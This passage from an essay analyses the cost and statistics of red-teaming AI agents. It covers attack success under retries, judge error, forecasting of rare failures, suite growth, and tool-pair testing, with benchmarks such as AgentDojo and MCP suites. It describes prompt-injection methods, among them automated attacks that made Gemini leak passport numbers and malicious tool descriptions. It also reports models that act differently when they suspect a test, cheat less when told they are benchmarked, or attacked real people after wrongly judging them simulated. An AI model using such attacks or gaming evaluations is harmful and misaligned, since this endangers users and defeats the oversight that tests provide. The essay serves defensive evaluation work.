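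Missing techniques are a worse problem, because no formula can correct for attacks that nobody tried. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed in each. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique but evidently hadn't explored it far enough. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a comparison of two search strategies. One had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while the other had a success rate of 40% and found 81. They recommend reporting both the success rate and the range of techniques that worked, which seems to me the right minimum for any claim about safety.

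### Attackers who try again

An attacker can email the refund agent many times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the agent fails on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

CAISI's hijacking experiment of January 2025 showed that real attempts are not independent. It tested five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, that average would have been close to 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

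The average also hid large differences between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, but it completed the file theft much less often. CAISI therefore advises testers to report each task separately and to consider how much damage an attack could do as well as how often it succeeds. Both recommendations cost money. Repeating 299 probes 25 times each takes 7,475 runs and raises the cost from $15 to $374.

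Every model in the red-teaming competition failed at least once, but each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. A model that fails once in 6,400 attempts would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 19,000. The more useful finding, reported by CAISI, is that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not simply follow how capable they were.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so p can rise during an attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. So a confidence interval from a fixed suite applies only to that suite. But test attackers often have advantages that real ones lack. Damianakis and Psounis told theirs the user's task and allowed them many attempts,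 and they note that a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks discovery with every failure.

### Judges that make mistakes

When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of probes, and the judge wrongly reports a failure on 1% of the probes the agent passes. In a run of 10,000 probes, which costs $500, there are 10 real failures and about 100 false alarms. Even if the judge catches all 10, only 9% of its reports are correct, and the measured failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

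The false alarms also make it harder to compare releases. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate rises only from about 1.1% to 1.2%. Detecting that change takes about 182,000 probes per release, or $9,100. With a perfect judge, it would take about 23,500 probes, or $1,175. A better judge, or a program that checks the fake ledger, can easily save more than it costs.

Missed failures also matter, though they add less to the budget. A judge that catches 80% of real failures raises the number of probes needed to detect a 1% failure rate from 299 to 373. The 91% accuracy that Gautam and colleagues reached for reported successes would be lower for a safer agent, because the share of correct reports falls as real failures become rarer.

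Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from old tests for cases in which the company's models had reached real outside systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found four incidents of the severity Anthropic was looking for, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about all four. At five cents per review, the second stage would cost $460,000. A narrower search would have been cheaper, but an earlier one that Anthropic ran on about 141,000 transcripts left out the records that contained the fourth incident.

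### Many categories at once

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable for one category. If an update changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm across 30 independent categories is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With the 59 categories in Netguru's largest set, it is 95%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 30 categories, giving each a limit of 0.17%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,700 probes per category instead of 2,300. Testing all 30 categories takes about 141,000 probes per release, eleven times as many as Netguru's full run, and costs about $7,000.

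A cheaper option is to use the ordinary 5% limit and rerun only the categories that raise an alarm, with fresh probes. If nothing has changed, this means one or two reruns per release, and the chance that any category raises a false alarm in both rounds is about 7%. Requiring two alarms makes the test less sensitive, since a real doubling that each round catches 80% of the time is caught by both only 64% of the time. For a serious harm, such as unauthorised payments, the shop might do better to investigate after the first alarm.

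### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A busy agent may handle more messages in a day than its testers can afford to send in a year. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that scale from a much smaller test. They measured how likely each query was to produce a failure, even when most replies to it were harmless. A query that produces a failure once in 500 tries will usually look safe if a tester sends it once, but its failure probability still helps in estimating the risk.

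Their method relies on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

**−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ**

C and k are constants, which the researchers estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In an invented example, one query in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time and one in 1,000 at least 1%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will fail at least 4.6% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

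Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in safety testing. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

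The method is cheap only when testers can read the probability of a harmful reply directly from the model. An agent's failure is usually a series of actions, so testers have to run each query many times and count the failures. When Jones and colleagues did this with a chat model, they took at least 100 replies per query. At that rate, 900 queries need 90,000 runs and cost $4,500, the same as sending 90,000 different queries once. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, but they did not test this.

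Forecasts can also help a red team choose an attacking model. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues asked whether a red team with a fixed budget would find a more dangerous query using a cheap model or one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

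The forecasts depend on future queries resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who use the model in new ways, so the forecasts are better suited to ordinary traffic than to a determined attacker.

### Agents that recognise a test

More probes reduce random error, but they can't correct for an agent that behaves differently under test than in real use. Recent models often notice signs of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

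A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so that figure does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test influences a specific choice by examining the model's internal state for signs of that influence. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to adjust a failure rate.

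One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment, chosen because the added line seemed likely to be revealing. If a company's test had a similar effect, running 100,000 probes would only produce a precise estimate of 7% for an agent that cheats 34% of the time.

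The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. This may explain part of the difference from peralice's result, because the line in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

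When a model is aware that it is being tested, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

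The shop can respond by making the refund agent's fake inbox look like the real one and comparing test results with a sample of real cases. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use in this way. The formulas above also apply to this sample. If the agent fails on 1% of real cases, the shop has to review about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

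## How costs grow with the number of releases

If a company runs the same suite on every release, its yearly bill is simple:

**yearly cost = releases per year × cost per run**

Netguru estimates that a full run costs $630. At that price, a shop that does a full run each time it updates its refund agent pays $7,560 a year if it updates monthly and $32,760 if it updates weekly.

But suites tend to grow, because each new attack that a red team finds joins the suite for every later release. If the suite starts with s probes and each release adds a more, the total after R releases is:

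**total probes = R × s + a × R(R − 1)/2**

The second part grows with the square of the number of releases, so doubling the releases roughly quadruples it. In the following example, the shop starts with Netguru's reduced suite of 2,550 probes, releases every week, adds 50 probes at each release and pays five cents a probe.

| Time | Releases | Total cost, fixed suite | Total cost, growing suite |
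|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52 | $6,630 | $9,945 |
| 2 years | 104 | $13,260 | $26,650 |
| 5 years | 260 | $33,150 | $117,325 |

The added probes account for a third of spending in the first year and 72% of the total over five years. The figure of 50 is invented, but at any steady rate of growth, added probes eventually account for most of the spending.

### Google's experience with ordinary software

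Google faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that tests most of the company's code. Developers were submitting about one change per second, and the system ran 150 million tests a day. Google had once tried to test every change separately, but the rate of changes and the number of tests were both growing roughly linearly, so the computing power needed each day grew with the square of time. The shop's needs grow more slowly because it releases at a steady rate and only its test suite grows. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google was running low on machines for testing by 2012.

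Google's first remedy was test selection, running only the tests that a change could affect. Each piece of Google's code comes with a list of the other pieces it needs. When a file changes, the system follows these lists backwards to find every test that depends on the file, directly or indirectly, and skips the rest.

The second remedy was batching. The system tested a snapshot of the code about every 45 minutes at busy times, instead of testing each change. If five changes in a batch affected the same test, the test ran once. Developers waited longer for results, and Memon and colleagues saw delays of up to nine hours.

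Selecting tests by dependency did not save enough, because most of the selected tests still passed. In a month of data from 2016, 91% of about 5.6 million tests passed at least once and never failed. Only 1.23% revealed that a developer had broken or repaired something. Tests more than ten dependency steps from the changed code rarely broke.

Google has since added a model that predicts which tests are likely to start failing. About every 20 minutes, the system runs the tests ranked most likely to do so, while the slower, comprehensive runs continue. Kondareddy and colleagues found that running 25% of the tests caught 85% of the breakages. The median time to detect a newly broken test fell from 107 minutes to 37.

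### Why selection is harder for an agent

The shop can save money by rerunning only the attack categories that a change affects. If a higher refund limit affects only four of the 30 categories in Netguru's suite, a selective run takes 1,680 probes and costs $84. In a year with six new models and 46 local changes like this one, the shop would pay $7,644 if it did full runs for the new models and selective runs for the other changes, compared with $32,760 for a full run on every release.

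The saving shrinks quickly if fewer changes are local. The agent uses its model and prompt for every email, so a change to either can affect all of its work. If 20 of the 46 changes edit the prompt and the shop gives each of them a full run, the bill rises to $18,564. Even adding a tool is not an entirely local change, because the agent usually sees the tool's description while it does other work. Google can trace dependencies through its code to find what a change might affect, but a new model comes with no list of the behaviours it might change.

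Prediction is also harder for a small company. Google's three months of data contained about 20,000 distinct breakages, while a company with 52 releases a year may have only a few dozen failures to learn from.

Google can also discard some failures that a red team has to keep. Some software tests are "flaky", meaning that they fail at random, for instance because a server responds slowly. About 40% of the tests that both passed and failed in the 2016 data were flaky, and Memon and colleagues filtered them out. An attack that works on an agent only some of the time still reveals a real weakness, because an attacker can try again.

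The shop can slow the growth of its suite by running old attacks less often. In the example above, it could run each new probe on the next ten releases and then retire it from the routine suite. Spending over five years would fall from about $117,000 to less than $40,000, not counting reruns of retired probes. The shop should still rerun those probes whenever the model changes.

Batching works for agents too, but when a batch fails, the shop must find the change that caused the failure. With eight changes in the batch, it can do this in three rounds, each time testing the version halfway through the remaining candidates. If the attack works 29% of the time, as AutoRISE's attacks on GPT-5.4 did, each round needs about nine replays. The 27 replays would cost only $1.35, but the shop must be able to rebuild the intermediate versions. This method can also mislead if two changes are dangerous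 only in combination.

### Daily testing for a year

Running Netguru's $630 suite every day would cost about $230,000 a year. Running the $127 version every day and the full suite once a month would cost about $54,000:

**365 × $127 + 12 × $630 = $53,915**

Both totals are estimates based on Netguru's assumed prices.

The cheaper plan saves 77%, but its reduced suite uses only three delivery methods, so an attack that needs a different one can go unnoticed until the next full run. The wait for that run averages 15 days and can last up to a month. If the agent fails on 1% of probes in one category, a reduced run (about 85 probes) has a 57% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 99% for a full run (420 probes).

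Repeated runs make up for some of this. A week of reduced runs adds up to 595 probes per category, which is more than one full run. If the agent stays the same and every probe is new, those runs have a better than 99% chance of revealing the 1% failure. The shop learns much less if it replays the same 85 probes every day.

Even the full suite may be too small. Netguru notes that its full configurations follow Promptfoo's recommended minimum settings, which nobody has independently validated as a benchmark.

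A company that releases every week can run the full suite once per release for $32,760 a year, which is less than either daily plan costs. But an unannounced change by the supplier could go unnoticed for a week. The best interval between runs depends on how much damage the agent could do before the next run.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. People found the first successful prompt injections by hand. DeepMind automated the work because manual testing could not keep up with the pace of model development or the randomness in the model's behaviour.

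Each test begins with an invented conversation that contains a private fact, such as the user's passport number. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains the attacker's hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that sends the correct number to the attacker, so a program can judge the result. The attacker doesn't know the number in advance and needs one message that works across many conversations.

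The published results cover three ways of writing that message:

- In TAP, an attacking model writes several versions and develops those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired tool call.
- In Actor-Critic, one model writes the message and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to obey.
- Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to obey.

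DeepMind first attacked Gemini 2.0 without any defences, in 12 combinations of private fact, tool and message format. In every combination, at least one method produced a message that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful attack against the small Flash version cost less than $10. At that price, one attack for each combination would cost less than $120 per release, not counting the pay of the staff who built the system.

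The team then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions. When it ran 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. New attacks, developed against Gemini 2.5 itself, did much better. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each method's best message obtained the passport number:

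| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. The TAP search that reached 94.6% needed 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, 20% more than replaying the 1,799 stored prompts. The search covered just one scenario, but it shows that looking for new attacks need not take many more queries than rerunning old ones.

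The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP remained so effective in the calendar scenario. It helped more when the team also inserted a warning not to reveal private information, which reduced TAP's success rate in that scenario to 6.2%. Such a warning can get in the way when a user wants to share private data. All of these results are for the model alone, and Google's products have further safeguards.

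DeepMind also limited its testing because of the computing cost, comparing defences in only one of the 12 combinations. The published results for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 cover two combinations, and for one message format the team relied on what it had seen in earlier models. DeepMind selected these tests by judgement, since no dependency list could show that the untested combinations were safe.

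### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

In October 2025, just after OpenAI released Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, Fortune (2025) reported that social media users were sharing successful prompt injections against it. One hid a "copy to clipboard" action behind a button on a web page. OpenAI said it had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

Two months later, OpenAI described a security update that its own testing had prompted. Its trained attacker had found a new class of prompt injection, including strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. Some of the attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model.

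The loop can start when the internal attacker finds a new attack, or when OpenAI notices a technique that real attackers are using and reproduces it. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently work and uses records of them to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. The company later extended the approach with GPT-Red.

OpenAI's account of the Atlas update omits the attack success rates before and after the fix, the number of runs and the costs. It is good evidence that automated attacks can lead to a real fix within months of a product's launch, but it doesn't show how much safer the fix made Atlas.

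The Atlas loop also exposes a gap in the formula for yearly cost. A fix is itself a change, so the repaired version needs another test. If a fraction q of versions fail and need a repair, the average number of runs per planned release is:

**runs per release = 1 / (1 − q)**

If half of all versions fail, the shop needs two runs per release on average, and its weekly full runs cost about $65,500 a year instead of $32,760.

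### How often models and agents change

The number of releases depends on whose changes the shop counts. At OpenAI, four dates in 2026 give a rough idea of the pace for major models:

- On 26 June, Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the government wanted a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards that its next major model, Astra, would need.
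- On 28 September, OpenAI postponed the model after that, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- On 5 November, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

These events are 44 days apart on average, or about eight a year. That figure is rough because the dates include preparations and a delay as well as launches, and leave out smaller updates. DeepSeek's ten documented releases in 19 months come to about six a year.

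Silent changes to any one endpoint seem to be rarer. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 changes, or about one per endpoint every 20 months, though their method may miss changes to filters.

Deployers probably change their agents more often than labs release models. Akto builds its advice around weekly releases and says agents change nearly every day, though it gives no survey evidence.

| Reason for a run | Runs per year | Full suite | Reduced suite |
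|---|---|---|---|
| Each documented DeepSeek release | about 6 | $3,780 | $762 |
| Each major OpenAI model | about 8 | $5,040 | $1,016 |
| Each weekly agent release | 52 | $32,760 | $6,604 |
| Every day | 365 | $229,950 | $46,355 |

A deployer that retests only when its supplier announces a new model pays a small fraction of what daily testing would cost, but leaves all of its own edits untested.

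Formal reviews can be much less frequent. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under EU rules OpenAI will reconsider the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This second requirement could matter more in practice, since a lab with eight major models a year will often have to revise a report before six months have passed.

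### Less time for tests, then more

Frequent releases leave less time for each test. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for those who tested GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change reckless.

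Testing each model for six months would be hard to sustain at the current pace of releases. At eight models a year, OpenAI would have four under test at any time, and each would be several releases old by the end of its test.

Even a short test can include many automated probes. At Netguru's rate of about 80 probes a minute, a red team could run about 800,000 in a week for about $40,000. Human testers can't speed up as much, because they need time to understand a new model, build realistic scenarios, invent attacks and investigate strange results. Cutting a test from months to days therefore probably reduces what people discover more than it reduces the number of probes.

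OpenAI began to slow down in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published in August, says that new safeguards are guiding the pace of development, and cites a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

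The same day, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because testing had found a serious problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the systems that contain models during research, which is a form of continuous automated red-teaming. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

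### What waiting costs

With the value lost while a release waits for its tests, the full cost of testing it is closer to:

**cost per release = cost of the run + days of delay × value of the update per day**

If an update to the refund agent would save the shop $200 a day in staff time, Netguru's full run of 2 hours 38 minutes delays savings of about $22. A three-day wait for someone to review the results costs $600, almost as much as the run itself. With weekly releases, these waits add $31,200 a year and nearly double the total cost, so the shop would gain more from a faster review than from cheaper tokens.

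Run time becomes a problem when changes are frequent. Testing ten separate changes a day with full runs would take more than 26 hours, so the shop would fall further behind each day unless it batched the changes or ran tests in parallel. Ten reduced runs, at 33 minutes each, would take five and a half hours.

Google avoids some of the waiting by running quick checks before a developer submits a change and more thorough tests afterwards. But Kondareddy and colleagues say that a developer may not learn of a broken test for four hours or more. By then, the developer may have lost track of the work, and the fault may have interrupted colleagues or delayed a product release. They also expect diminishing returns from faster detection, since cutting the time from half a day to an hour may matter a lot, while cutting it from 30 minutes to ten may not.

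An agent's developers could also finish testing after release. However, Google can usually undo a bad change to its code before it reaches a product. If the refund agent is already answering customers, the shop can restore the old version but may not recover any money wrongly refunded. Testing after release makes more sense for a change of tone than for a higher refund limit. An urgent security fix may also justify it.

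Delay also gives a lab's competitors time to catch up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and it says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company now wants labs to agree on thresholds at which each must show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. If rivals had to stop for the same checks, a lab would lose less ground by taking the time to do them properly.

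## How costs grow with each connected tool

The shop has to repeat its tests for each new release, and each new tool adds more tests because hostile text that arrives through one tool can make the agent misuse another. A hostile email from a customer might lead the refund agent to issue a refund, change a delivery address or search the customer database, so the shop has to test each possibility.

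### Pairs and chains of tools

The simplest attack involves two tools, one that brings in the hostile text and one that the agent misuses. Longer attacks use a tool in between. For instance, an email might tell the agent to look up another customer's address and post it on an outside website. For n tools, the number of possible cases is:

**ordered pairs = n × (n − 1)**

**ordered chains of three = n × (n − 1) × (n − 2)**

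Order matters because an email that triggers a refund is a different attack from a refund record that triggers an email.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Cost of testing every pair | Ordered chains of three | Cost of testing every chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | $300 | 60 | $900 |
| 10 | 90 | $1,350 | 720 | $10,800 |
| 11 | 110 | $1,650 | 990 | $14,850 |
| 20 | 380 | $5,700 | 6,840 | $102,600 |

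Running 300 probes per case gives a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 1% of the time. At an assumed five cents per probe, each case costs $15. An eleventh tool adds 20 ordered pairs, because it can come before or after each of the other ten, and it also adds 270 three-tool chains. Testing just the 20 new pairs every week costs $15,600 a year.

Real agents usually have fewer dangerous pairs than the formula for ordered pairs gives. A currency converter never returns text that a stranger wrote, and some tools can't do much damage. If four of the ten tools can bring in hostile text and three can do harm, the shop has at most 12 pairs to test. But the formula leaves out attacks that use one tool twice, such as reading an email and then forwarding it.

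### How benchmarks build their cases

To build *InjecAgent*, a public set of tests, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) went through 330 tools by hand and found 17 that return text an outsider could have written, such as product reviews or shared notes. They wrote one user request for each of these 17 tools and combined it with 62 attacker instructions, each for a different harmful tool, which made 17 × 62 = 1,054 cases. Pairing each of the 330 tools with every other would have made 108,570 cases.

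Just over half of InjecAgent's test cases are chains of three tools, in which the agent reads the hostile text, fetches private data and emails it to the attacker. The last tool always sends a message, so the number of chains grows no faster than the number of tool pairs. InjecAgent is also cheap to run because it has no working tools. Each test starts after the agent has received the hostile text, and GPT-4 generates the private data when a chain needs it.

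Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, counted tasks instead of tools. They built four separate environments and, within each, combined every user task with every attacker goal:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (office chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
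| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Keeping the environments separate limits the total to 629 cases, whereas testing a single agent on every goal during every task would take 2,619. Running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, or 5.6 cents per case.

AgentDojo has since grown to 949 cases, and all of the growth is in the workspace environment, which now has 560. That environment has 40 user tasks, which implies 14 attacker goals, up from six. The eight new goals therefore added 320 cases.

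Attack success rates depend heavily on how much effort goes into the attack. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AgentDojo's standard attack once per case against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, it succeeded in 10.4% of the 949 cases. Climbing the Hill, the trained attacker, needed about 94,900 runs of the agent to reach 87%. At five cents a run, the standard attack would cost $47 and Climbing the Hill more than $4,700. Success also varied between groups of tools. With a smaller budget, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 97% of cases in the three smaller environments and 75% in workspace. Better-defended models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, are much harder to break.

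### Connecting many tools at once

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A supplier runs a program called a server, which sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a request format. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the model reads these descriptions as trusted text, so a malicious description can change what the agent does. In principle, every connected tool therefore gives an attacker a way in, even if the agent never uses it.

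One connection can add dozens of tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists MCP servers for Playwright (browser control, 33 tools), Atlassian (office software, 73 tools) and GitLab (code hosting, 117 tools). If the shop connected its ten-tool agent to the GitLab server, the number of ordered pairs of tools would rise from 90 to 16,002, and testing every pair would cost about $240,000.

Each probe would cost more too, because agents usually send the tool descriptions to the model with every request. AgentDojo's descriptions take up to 4,000 tokens for at most 28 tools, or about 140 tokens each. At that length, GitLab's 117 tools would add about 16,000 tokens to every request, more than three times what Netguru assumes for a whole probe. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost, and some agents load only the tools that look relevant.

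*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a successor to these benchmarks for MCP, kept costs low by choosing cases by type of attack. It ran five variants of each of 25 attack types three times on nine models, using 16 MCP servers with 75 tools. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 3,375 runs, with average success rates ranging from 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 82% for Grok 4.3. API fees for the seven commercial models came to $59.75, or about 2.3 cents per run. But 75 tools make 5,550 ordered pairs, and 125 scenarios can cover only a small part of them, so even a model with a very good score would be untested on most pairs. The models were those available in May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

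Two of the 25 attack types succeeded in every run on every model, because they exploit the software or network around the model. The shop should rerun tests like these when that software changes, but can probably skip them when only the model changes.

Other MCP benchmarks have more cases. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) has 2,000 attacks and 405 tools, and it actually runs the tools. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,876 attack tasks for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* and found that hostile instructions in tool descriptions generally worked better than those in the data an agent reads. Even Claude Code, the most resistant agent they tested, failed about a quarter of the time.

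### Six configurations instead of 1,024

An agent's security can also depend on which tools are switched on. A fraud-checking tool, for example, may stop an attack that succeeds without it. Ten optional tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations, and running Netguru's reduced suite on all of them would cost about $130,000.

A covering array is a much smaller set of configurations that still includes every combination of settings for any two tools: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six configurations are enough for ten tools, labelled A to J here:

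| Configuration | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each tool is on in a different set of three of the last five configurations, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. The sets also differ, so each tool in a pair is on at least once while the other is off. Both tools are off in configuration 1. Running the reduced suite on all six configurations costs $762.

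Six configurations is also the minimum for ten tools. In 1973, Gyula Katona and, independently, Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer proved how many on/off settings a given number of configurations can cover in this way. The limit is 4 settings for 5 configurations, 10 for 6, 15 for 7 and 35 for 8. An eleventh tool therefore requires a seventh configuration, which costs another $127.

Restrictions make the problem harder, as when the refund tool may not work without the order database. *SeqTG* (2026) notes that finding the smallest covering array under such restrictions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, which both appear in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can find a reasonably small one. In SeqTG's trials, PICT and a similar program used about 40% of their tests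 to cover the last 10% of pairs. A company could save money by stopping early, but it might leave a dangerous pair untested.

Pairwise coverage can miss problems that need three tools. In the table above, A, F and I are never on together, so an attack that uses all three can't succeed in any of the six configurations. A design that the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946 covers every on/off combination of any three tools in twelve configurations, for up to 11 tools. Testing all twelve would cost the shop $1,524.

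A covering array also specifies only which tools to switch on. The red team still has to attack the ordered pairs within each configuration, so the method doesn't reduce 90 pairs to six tests. It works best for bugs that appear every time the conditions are right, whereas an attack on an agent may succeed only occasionally. SeqTG describes pairwise testing as popular in industry because it finds many faults with few tests, but that experience is with ordinary software. Nobody seems to have published a trial of covering arrays on an AI agent's tools.

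### Building and resetting the test environment

Each new tool also needs a safe stand-in for testing that accepts the same requests as the real tool and returns believable answers. Token counts don't include the cost of this stand-in.

DTap, built by Chen and colleagues, simulates more than 50 services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Together, the simulations and tests took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months and used $120,000 in API credits. That is about 2.4 hours and $18 in API credits for each of the 6,682 tasks, including the harmless ones. At my assumed rate of $100 an hour, the labour cost about $1.6 million, 13 times as much as the API credits.

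Resetting the environment also takes time. *SecPO* (2026) describes agent tests in which every attempted injection gets a fresh environment, because a refund or email left over from one attempt could affect the next. If a reset takes 30 seconds, Netguru's 12,600 probes need 105 hours of resets. DTap's services can return to a saved state on request, and testers can run many copies in parallel to save time.

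Testing on live accounts avoids the work of building a test environment but can do real harm. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. On a live account, the action would already have taken effect by the time the agent refused.

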